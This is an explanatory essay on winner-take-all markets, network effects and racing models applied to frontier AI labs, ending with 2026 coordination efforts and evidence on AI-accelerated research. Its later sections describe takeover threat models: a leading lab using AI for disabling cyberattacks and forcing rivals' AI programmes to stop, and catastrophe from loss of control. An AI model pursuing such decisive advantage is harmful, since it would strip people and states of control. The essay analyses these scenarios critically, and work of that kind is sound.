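# Winner-take-all markets and the assumption of a decisive AI race

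## What makes a market winner-take-all or winner-take-most?

In a winner-take-all market, small differences in performance produce very large differences in reward. Sport and popular music are the familiar examples. The singer whom listeners rank first may be only slightly better than the one they rank fiftieth, but she earns many times as much. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook set out the idea in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) and argued that such markets had spread far beyond sport and music. In a winner-take-most market, one firm holds most of the sales or users, but smaller rivals survive.

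People now apply both phrases to artificial intelligence. Many of them assume that one laboratory will pull ahead and gain so much that coming second will be worth little. That assumption rests on two separate economic theories. The theory of superstar pay deals with technology that lets the best performer serve everybody, and the theory of network effects deals with products that become more useful as more people use them.

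### Pay by rank

Most jobs pay roughly by output. *Falling Behind*, Frank's (2007) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the example of piece-rate work, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1% more than a coworker who assembles 100. The worker's pay depends on absolute performance, the amount a person produces. The same is true of a wheat farmer, whose buyer pays for the wheat however much the neighbours grew. In a winner-take-all market, rewards depend on relative performance, which is how well a competitor does compared with rivals.

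Frank gives the example of income tax software. Scores of programs, perhaps hundreds, once competed for American taxpayers. When buyers agreed on which was the most complete and easiest to use, the lower-ranked programs quickly disappeared. Intuit's TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals, but its developer earned vastly more than theirs.

A small lead can earn a large reward only if the top performer can serve everyone. A tax accountant can see only so many clients in a season, while a software company can copy its program for any number of them. Frank makes the same point about recorded music and the printing press, which let a few gifted writers displace village storytellers. Buyers must also agree on who is best and be able to reach that seller. The best tire maker in Akron, Ohio, could once count on selling tires in northern Ohio. Now its customers compare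 it with the best tire makers in the world, and most buy from a handful of firms.

The easiest condition to overlook is open bidding for the top performers, and baseball shows why it matters. National television greatly increased the money a star player could bring in during the 1950s, yet salaries barely grew over the following decades. Owners kept the extra money because a rule called the reserve clause tied each player to the team that had drafted him and barred other owners from making him an offer. The pitcher Andy Messersmith successfully challenged the rule in 1975. Salaries then rose sharply, and by the time of Frank's testimony they averaged almost $3 million a year.

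Sherwin Rosen had already worked out this mechanism in a 1981 article, "The Economics of Superstars". He argued, according to the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), that producers normally find it harder to serve more customers as they grow. When a new technology removes that difficulty, the best producers expand and take customers from the less talented.

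In a later version of the model, theatres of different sizes each hire one actor. A theatre's revenue is π(st)^(1/φ), where s is its size, t is the actor's talent, π is the price of entertainment and φ measures how costly it is to operate on a large scale. Extra talent is worth most in the biggest theatre, so the best actor ends up there. If a new technology cuts φ from 1 to 0.5, a pairing of theatre and actor with twice the st of another goes from earning twice as much revenue to earning four times as much, even though nobody has become more talented. The stars' larger output also pushes down π, and some performers at the bottom leave because they can no longer earn as much as they would in another trade.

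All of this requires that customers cannot replace one very talented person with several less talented ones. If two mediocre surgeons were as good as one excellent surgeon, the excellent surgeon could earn at most what the two earn together.

Frank and Cook applied Rosen's mechanism more broadly. They told economists to consider the position before the person, because a slightly better salesperson hardly matters in a children's shoe shop but matters a great deal when the customers are the world's largest pension funds. They argued that small differences in ability had also come to matter greatly in management, publishing, software and many other fields. Their encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society* describes such markets as wasteful to the extent that contestants spend heavily on efforts that cancel each other out, a claim that Rosen's theory of earnings does not require.

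They offered thin evidence for their thesis. In *Losing Argument*, a review of the book for Reason, the columnist James Glassman wrote that he could find nothing in it besides "juicy anecdotes" about film stars and athletes. He also suggested other explanations for rising pay. Hollywood studios and team owners had once acted as cartels to hold pay down, so star salaries might have risen only because the cartels collapsed. The pay of chief executives, which one consultant estimated had risen from about 35 times a factory worker's wage in 1974 to about 120 times, might reflect larger companies or more productive executives.

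The complaint was fair. The baseball story, in particular, fits Glassman's account about as well as it fits Frank's. Separating the two explanations required a case in which the reach of performers changed while the rest of the economy stayed the same.

### The television experiment

Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, studied the early years of American television, when stations had to film live and close to their own antennas. A new station therefore gave local entertainers a much bigger audience but did not help the careers of entertainers elsewhere. In the 2021 version of the study, Koenig estimated that a successful entertainer drew a live audience of a few hundred people before television, and roughly ten times that on television.

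He compared 722 local labour markets across the censuses of 1940 to 1970, following actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers as television stations opened in some places and not in others. Stations may have opened in cities that were already booming, so this comparison alone could not show that television caused any change in pay. But in 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, discovered an error in its model of how signals travelled and froze new licences for about four years. Cities that had been next in line got no station during the freeze, for reasons unrelated to their entertainers, and top entertainers' pay there did not change. In the cities that did get stations, television did not change the pay of doctors, engineers and managers.

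According to estimates in Koenig's online appendix, each local station raised the share of entertainers who earned enough to rank in the top 1% of all Americans by 4.14 percentage points, or 92%. Pay at the 99th percentile of local entertainers rose by about 20%, though the data are consistent with anything from 5% to 35%. The gains were larger nearer the top. The share of all entertainers' income going to the top 10% of entertainers grew by about a quarter, and the share going to the top 1% of entertainers grew by 57%.

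Entertainers below star level lost out, since audiences who could watch a star at home had less reason to pay for lesser local acts. The number of entertainment jobs fell by roughly 13%, and the American Economic Association notes that middle-income jobs suffered most, as Rosen's theory implies.

Koenig traced 59 of the most successful television performers back to their 1940 census records. About 60% had already been in the top tenth of earners before television arrived, which suggests that television mostly raised the pay of people who were already at the top, rather than rewarding a different kind of talent.

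His appendix also bears on Glassman's point about cartels. Top pay hardly grew in cities with a single station, but rose sharply where two or more stations could bid for the same performers. The estimates are imprecise, and the single-station result should not carry too much weight, but the pattern matches baseball before and after Messersmith. Wider reach creates the value, and competition among employers determines whether the star receives it. Glassman was right that open bidding mattered, but wrong, at least for entertainers, to suppose that it might be the full explanation.

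The local stars did not last. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could broadcast the same recorded show across the country, and the advantage of having a local station disappeared from the data. A performer who wins in a city-sized market can lose when the market becomes national. Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, had a loyal following on a Los Angeles station but failed when he tried for national fame. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the opening of shopping malls.

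Koenig studied pay in one unusual trade, and he expects superstar effects to be weak where workers can easily replace one another. His results confirm that technology that extends workers' reach can concentrate rewards, but they don't show whether a single company can capture a whole industry. The usual argument that one can relies on a different mechanism, in which the winning product need not be the best.

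### When users attract users

A network effect exists when a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, becomes more useful as more of the people its users want to reach join it. Sometimes the effect works through a third party. People who buy a games console do not care much about other owners, but developers make more games for a console that many people own.

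Such products offer little when they have few users, so they attract few users at first. *Super Thinking*, a 2019 book by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and the statistician Lauren McCann, explains this problem to general readers using the term critical mass. Shortform's *Super Thinking*, an overview of the book, traces the term to physics, where it means the amount of material needed for a nuclear chain reaction. SoBrief's summary of the book also lists network effects among its models. For businesses, according to Shortform's *PDF Summary: Super Thinking*, the tipping point comes when a product has won over the early majority, the people who adopt it after the first enthusiasts have made it popular.

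Weinberg and McCann's tipping point is a looser idea than the one economists use when they say that a market tips. A whole product category can pass it with five healthy companies selling in that category. Economists mean the point at which one product's lead in users starts to attract most of the remaining users, which takes customers away from rivals.

Suppose a product's value to a user is its quality plus 10 times its share of all users. If two products of equal quality hold 60% and 40% of the market, the larger offers 6 points of network value and the smaller offers 4. The smaller product must therefore become better by more than 2 points to win a new user. If it is only 1 point better, new users choose the larger product even though its quality is lower. As the leader's share grows, the smaller product needs a bigger quality advantage, more than 4 points when the split is 70% to 30%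 and more than 8 when it is 90% to 10%. The same formula shows why a new product may need a critical mass of users. If using no such product is worth 3 points to people and a new one has a quality of 1, nobody gains by joining until it has more than 20% of potential users.

Existing users are harder to win than new ones because they face a switching cost, which is the money, time or data a customer loses by moving to a rival. With a switching cost of 3 points, the smaller product must be better by more than 5 points to pull anyone away from the leader. Saylor Academy's online business textbook describes a challenger's task in much the same way, with a further obstacle in the games, films or programs that already exist for the leading product. Its example of a worse product winning is Sony's PlayStation 2, which outsold Microsoft's original Xbox even though nearly every reviewer thought the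 Xbox was the better machine.

The contest between two high-definition video discs, Blu-ray and HD-DVD, is a clear example of a market that tipped to one winner. The discs were incompatible, and many customers put off buying a player until they could see which format the studios would support. Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance* recounts that Warner Bros. announced in early 2008 that it would release no more films on HD-DVD. With other studios also leaving, HD-DVD players became almost worthless, and the format folded within weeks.

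Expectations strongly influenced that outcome. A widespread belief that a market will have a single winner can help produce one. Even if two products begin with equal libraries, the market may still tip if buyers come to believe that one will eventually lead, because they then buy that one and the studios follow them.

Market shares alone cannot show how much network effects matter, since a product may lead because it is good or cheap. To isolate the effect, the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Pradeep Chintagunta built a model of the 1990s contest between Sony's first PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 in which they could switch network effects off. Sony charged game developers half the royalty that Nintendo did and by June 1997 had 285 games to Nintendo's 17, but Nintendo's console was cheaper. When the economists set buyers' preference for a large game library fairly low, Nintendo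 gained the larger share over time, but when they raised it, the market tipped and Sony took about 83%. They estimated, as Chicago Booth reports, that network effects increased market concentration by at least 23 percentage points. The estimate comes from a simulation of one generation of consoles and depends on how far ahead buyers were looking, though these limitations would be unlikely to explain away an effect that large.

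### What stops a market from tipping

In the same example, the smaller product can survive if the two products interoperate, so that a user of either can reach the users of both. Each then offers the full 10 points of network value, and the 2-point handicap disappears. Email works this way, so people don't have to choose a provider based on how many customers it has.

Multi-homing, or using several competing products at once, has a milder effect of the same kind. If half of each product's users also use the other, the leader reaches 80% of all users and the smaller product 70%, so the handicap falls from 2 points to 1.

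Varied tastes can outweigh the network effect. Suppose people's preferences are spread evenly, from favoring the leader by 15 points of quality to favoring the smaller product by 15. When the leader has 60% of the market and the smaller product has 40%, the smaller product wins everyone who prefers it by more than 2 points. That is 43% of new users, so its share slowly recovers. If tastes range only 5 points either way, it wins just 30% of new users and falls further behind. The dividing line in this example is a range of 10 points either way, which equals the weight on the network.

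Finally, many network effects are local. A person who wants to message her colleagues does not care what the rest of the world uses. If 90% of them use the product with the smaller national share, the national leader has an 8-point handicap at that office.

The market for flash memory cards, which store pictures in cameras, did not tip when one might have expected it to. Between 2003 and 2006, CompactFlash, Memory Stick, Secure Digital and several other formats shared the sales, with no obvious movement towards a single one. The cards were as incompatible as the two video discs, but a cheap USB reader could copy photographs from any of them to a computer, so the buyer of a less popular card lost very little.

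Markets that stay divided have drawbacks too. According to Saylor Academy, mobile phones before the iPhone differed so much in screens, keys and software that one games company had to produce 56 versions of Monopoly for a single phone network.

Many real markets fall somewhere between the video discs and the memory cards, and are better called winner-take-most. A leader can win over everyone who is nearly indifferent but still fail to attract people with strong tastes or special needs. Microsoft Windows dominated desktop computers for years while Apple's Mac OS and the free system Linux kept tiny shares. *Winner Takes Most*, a post on the venture investor's blog AVC, lists Google in search, Amazon in online retail, Facebook in social networking and Uber in ride-hailing, and attributes their positions mainly to network effects. The investor's firm looks for network effects when it chooses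 investments, so the list probably favours companies that have them. Uber is the weakest example, since a passenger can keep two ride-hailing apps on one phone and take whichever car is nearer.

The two terms also describe different things, and people who use them interchangeably can infer a monopoly that the evidence does not show. Winner-take-all, as Frank and Cook define it, describes how steeply reward rises with performance, while winner-take-most describes how sales are divided among sellers. Novelists work in a winner-take-all market by Frank and Cook's definition, because a few earn millions and most cannot get a book into print. Yet several novelists always have bestsellers at the same time, and none of them sells most of the novels.

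## Why does competing for one large prize waste effort and raise risk?

Frank and Cook (2013), in *Winner-Take-All Markets*, argue that tournament-like markets attract a wastefully large share of talent and money. They describe two kinds of waste. The first is excess entry, in which more people or firms compete for a prize than would maximize total output net of costs. Many novelists who never get published, for example, could have made a decent living doing something else. The second is the positional arms race, in which rivals' spending largely cancels out because only rank earns a reward.

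### Too many contestants

Suppose singers compete to make the year's one hit record, and each gives up a job worth 10 to enter. Each singer's talent is a random draw between 0 and 100, and she doesn't learn it until she has recorded. The best singer earns an amount equal to her talent, and the rest earn nothing. With n entrants, the best singer's expected talent is 100n/(n + 1).

| Entrants | Expected value of the hit | Value of the jobs given up | Net output | Each singer's expected earnings |
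|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 20 | 46.7 | 33.3 |
| 3 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 50 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| 9 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 10 |

Net output peaks at 46.7 with two singers, but a third has good reason to join because she expects to earn 25 and gives up only 10. Her entry raises the hit's expected value by 8.3, which is less than the value of the job she left. The other 16.7 of her expected earnings comes at the expense of the two singers already competing, and she has no reason to count their loss. More singers join for the same reason until there are nine. Each then expects to earn exactly the 10 she gave up, and net output is zero.

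The example overstates the waste if people know something about their own talent, because those with little chance of winning would not enter. Frank and Cook also blame excess entry on overconfidence, which increases the waste.

Fischbacher and Thöni (2007), in *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, tested whether people stop entering a contest when entering pays less on average than staying out. Players in groups of 7 or 11 decided whether to enter without seeing each other's choices. Staying out paid 40 or 50 points with equal probability. The experimenters picked one entrant at random to win the prize, and the other entrants got nothing. The prize was 100 points for a lone entrant, 130 if two entered, 155 if three did and 175 if four did.

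A group earned most in total with one entrant, because a second added 30 points to the prize but gave up the 45 points paid for staying out. Self-interest should still have led three players to enter, since each could expect 51.7 points. A fourth entrant would have cut that to 43.8, less than the payoff for staying out. Allowing for players who choose at random whether to enter, the theory predicted an average of 3 to 3.8 entrants in groups of either size. The actual average was 4.11 in the groups of 7 and 5.32 in the groups of 11.

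Players guessed the number of other entrants correctly on average, so the extra entry did not come from underestimating the competition. Their attitudes to risk did not explain who entered either. Fischbacher and Thöni conclude that at least some people get some benefit from entering besides the money. They ran no comparison game in which entrants shared a prize of the same expected value, so the all-or-nothing prize may not have caused the extra entry. Still, in earlier market-entry experiments where every entrant received the same payoff, the number of entrants had usually settled quickly at the predicted level.

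### Spending that cancels out

A positional arms race can waste money even when the number of contestants is right. If two record companies with equally good singers compete for a hit worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning it. An advertising campaign costs 20 and raises a company's chance to 75% if its rival does not advertise, so the company pays 20 to gain 25 in expected value. The rival now has a 25% chance and can get back to 50% by spending 20 as well. Each company then has the same 50% chance as before but is 20 poorer.

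Frank and Cook propose smaller top prizes and cooperative agreements to limit some forms of competition. Both remedies work in these examples. If the two companies agree not to advertise, they save 40 between them. If the hit is worth only 50, the extra 25 percentage points are worth 12.5, so neither company will pay 20 for them. A 65% tax on the singers' prize would also stop entry at two, because a third singer could expect to keep only 8.75.

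The obvious objection is that contests get results. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to choose a locomotive design. One entrant was powered by a horse, another was an ambitious machine that might have failed badly, and the winner was *Rocket*, a steam engine that combined several recent innovations. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) uses the trials to introduce a model in which contestants choose how hard to work and how big a gamble to take. For a wide range of effort costs, an organizer with a fixed sum to hand out gets the most effort by giving all of it to the winner. Earlier models, in which contestants could not gamble, gave mixed answers. In those models, a single prize could even produce the least effort of any way of dividing the money if each extra unit of effort cost more than the last.

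This is a good argument for prizes, but Frank and Cook were asking a different question. The organizer wants output and does not subtract what the contestants spend to produce it. Someone who cared only about the quality of the hit record would welcome nine singers. Kim and colleagues also hold the number of contestants constant, which rules out excess entry. In their model, a failed gamble hurts only the contestant who took it.

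### When a failed gamble hurts everyone

In a race to build advanced AI, one competitor's mistake could harm all the others. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, the value of finishing first weakens the incentive to be careful.

Suppose the two companies from the advertising example are now building AI, and each can skip its safety tests. Skipping them is free and raises a company's chance of winning as much as advertising did, but each company that skips adds a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. A company that skips while its rival tests can expect 67.5 instead of 50. If both skip, the chance of disaster is 19% and each expects only 40.5, but a company that went back to testing alone would expect even less, 22.5. If the two instead split the prize equally regardless of who finishes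 first, skipping the tests would lower a company's expected payoff from 50 to 45, so both would test.

### A model of three racing labs

The economist Gan built a fuller version in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three frontier labs, companies whose AI models are among the most capable, divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research. A lab that chooses 50% finishes in 18 months, and one that chooses 25% finishes in 22.1 months. The difference is small because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it for the later stages.

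The hazard at any moment is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe, such as loss of control over AI, would occur. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to a total hazard of 0.12, which means a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. More capable AI is more dangerous, but safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous level better prepared, though it also spends longer there. The value of a month, V, is how much total hazard falls if every lab arrives one month later. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all of them hoped to gain.

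The labs also compete for a commercial prize, meaning market leadership and the profits that come with it. Gan uses a standard formula called a logit contest to give each lab's chance of winning:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (e^(−κT_1) + … + e^(−κT_N))

Here p_n is the probability that lab n wins, T_n is its arrival date in months and N is the number of labs. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly an earlier arrival raises a lab's chance of winning. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by e^κ. If κ is zero, the winner is drawn at random, regardless of arrival dates. If κ is very large, the first lab to arrive is almost certain to win, and the race is winner-take-all. In Gan's main case, κ is 0.075, so a year's lead over each of two rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

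Now consider a lab deciding whether to slow down by one more month. Its rivals keep their own dates, so the delay removes only V/N from the industry's total hazard. The delay costs the lab r, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff comes later. It also lowers the lab's odds of winning, which costs κ(N − 1)π/N. In that expression π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and the remainder is value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The lab stops slowing down when benefit equals cost, V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

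V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule that sets one research share for every lab gives a much lower threshold. All the labs arrive later together, so the full V counts and no lab's odds change. The best common rule for the labs as a group therefore keeps slowing them until V = r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month and π at one half. This makes the racing threshold 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. The κ term arises for the same reason as the third singer's earnings, since any improvement in one lab's odds comes entirely at its rivals' expense.

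| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three racing labs, κ halved | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three racing labs, κ doubled | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize ignores arrival dates | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
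| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06% is close to a complete halt, so the 69-month result depends on far more than a modest slowdown. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule gives a 47% chance of catastrophe. Halving κ, so that the market rewards a lead less steeply, lowers the risk in this model almost as much without any rule.

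Labs can act only on what they believe κ to be. Gan does not model mistaken beliefs, but the model is easy to extend to them. If all three labs thought κ was twice its true value, they would race through the takeoff period in 14.6 months for an advantage they would never get from the market.

The contest raises the risk of catastrophe, and so does each lab's disregard for the danger its speed creates for the others. Gan removes these two causes one at a time, in both orders. Removing the contest first cuts the catastrophe probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count the full hazard of its own research, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

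Restraint by a single lab helps much less than a common rule. When one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals go from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 57%.

In Gan's model, labs slow to the pace of the common rule if they all publish all their capability findings at once, even though each can build on the others' work. The labs then advance together, so none can get ahead. Any research a lab adds also speeds up the whole industry, so the lab weighs the industry's full hazard against its own gain from finishing sooner. Real publication would fall well short of this. A delay before release gives the publishing lab a head start, and secret research gives it a private reason to speed up. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

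### Where the numbers come from

All of these are scenario numbers. The 75% and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so, rather than estimating κ from any market. This calculation determines only the product of κ and π, so a small prize that depends heavily on arriving early would fit as well as a large one that depends on it weakly.

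The model therefore cannot show that the AI prize is winner-take-all, because it starts from the assumption that labs race and the contest is made strong enough to explain the racing. In the main case, a lab with a year's lead still has a 45% chance of losing, which is not especially close to winner-take-all. If the model is roughly right, a prize that only favours arriving early is enough to produce a dangerous race.

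The conclusion also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap. Below about 12%, the contest explains nothing, because discounting and disregard for other labs' losses would alone push research above 50%. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

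The labs in Gan's model never respond to what their rivals do, though real labs surely would. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance. By Gan's summary, the firms may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back.

### Attempts to slow down in September 2026

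Several lab leaders have publicly called for something like a common rule. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in a federal court in California. They argue that an agreement among rivals to progress more slowly than they would under competition is illegal and lowers the value of those subscriptions.

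*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement in which senior lab employees acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs object to companies slowing down together, but not to a company slowing down on its own. In Gan's model, slowing down alone achieves little and coordinated restraint works, so the plaintiffs' position would forbid a private version of the restraint that works. It would also forbid the kind of agreement Frank and Cook recommend. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements under competition law, however, since firms can also agree to hold back at their customers' expense.

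The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while Altman said the labs need not wait for one. Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. He has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of AI development. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes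 it as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres and plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord could still reduce risk if its audits push labs to take more care. Gan tests a case in which every lab raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, which is more than the accord requires. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further, but the labs respond to the added safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4.1%. Writing the accord's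 four promises into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

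## Could one AI lab turn a small lead into a lasting win?

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean that one lab will earn most of the industry's profits, much as Google did in search, or that one lab or state will become so powerful that nobody can resist it. Either could happen without the other. A lab could earn most of the profits and still have to obey the government where it operates. A government could seize a lab's best model and use it to dominate other states, and the lab's shareholders might get nothing.

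A decisive strategic advantage would give a lab far more than higher sales than its competitors. Nick Bostrom, who named the concept in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines it as a lead in technology or power large enough "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects statements of both claims. Anthropic made the commercial claim in a pitch deck, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That could come true even if rivals stayed in business, permanently a year behind. A decisive strategic advantage requires a gap so wide that rivals cannot defend themselves.

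### The case for a decisive lead

Bostrom's argument depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If the change takes decades, rivals have time to catch up. If it takes days or weeks, the first project may finish before the second has properly begun, and the first project's owner can then stop anyone else from finishing. If it takes months or a few years, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

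The main reason to expect a fast change is that AI can speed up AI research. Once AI systems do most of the research, the lab with the best systems improves them fastest, so its lead grows. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in a decisive race expect the leader to turn the same systems to military work, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and then make its lead permanent by forcing all other AI programmes to stop, through threats or attack.

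Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI keeps building better AI, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". Those months could separate a roughly human-level system from a far superhuman one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a milder claim, that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Aschenbrenner's claim applies only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and most of the dispute is about whether there will be one.

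### What six months are worth

Suppose the second-placed lab reaches every level of capability six months after the leader. The leader is then 2^(6/d) times as capable as the follower, where d is the number of months capability takes to double. That is about 1.4 times if capability doubles yearly, and 64 times if it doubles monthly. Copying can remove most of this advantage. If it cuts the follower's lag to one month while capability still doubles monthly, the leader is only twice as capable.

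The figure of 64 also holds only if the follower gets no faster until its models are as good as the leader's were when the speed-up began. Suppose both labs switch from yearly to monthly doubling on the same day, because both can buy or build equally good research tools. The leader stays 1.4 times ahead, while the follower's lag shrinks from six months to about two weeks. Whether AI-accelerated research produces a runaway lead therefore depends heavily on which labs can use the AI.

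To win customers, a lab has to sell access to its best models, which lets rivals copy them and use them for research. A lab that wanted a decisive advantage would do better to keep its best models for its own researchers, but it would give up revenue that could have paid for more computing power.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on acceleration comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

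METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

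Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A lab can also speed up by buying more chips, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its rivals could use some of its knowledge, so at least part of its position depends on keeping secrets.

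Anthropic had been cautious in public about the speed-up from AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up might have passed 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

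Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude is partly rating its own contribution. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Such a steep rise from almost nothing is a weak basis for predicting a date, but it would be rash to assume that the rise is about to level off. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

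### Why a faster lab may not be pulling away

METR's headline figure compares Anthropic with its own past. A lab that doubles its pace gains on its rivals only if they speed up by less, and there is good evidence that earlier accelerations were shared across labs. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score from any lab began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with frontier labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, and more than one lab used these techniques.

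The lead also moved between labs during that period. Among models that do not reason at length before answering, Epoch AI lists record scores by OpenAI in May 2024, Anthropic in June, Google DeepMind in September, Anthropic in October, Google DeepMind in December and OpenAI again by February 2025. If being ahead helped a lab pull further ahead, first place should not have changed so often. But AI did little of the research at that time, so these records are weak evidence about what happens once AI does most of it.

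Public scores may also hide a growing gap. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump and then progress at the old rate, and that the steady acceleration shows up when METR adds unreleased models. OpenAI and Google may also have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. To find out whether any lab is extending its lead, an evaluator would have to compare the labs' internal models at the same date.

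### Gradual progress and catching up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being first to reach any particular level of AI would give a decisive advantage. Believers in a decisive lead seem to expect some level at which AI can defeat everyone one level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is at least as plausible that the advantage depends on the size of the gap, so that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one just behind it. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how quickly AI could manufacture them.

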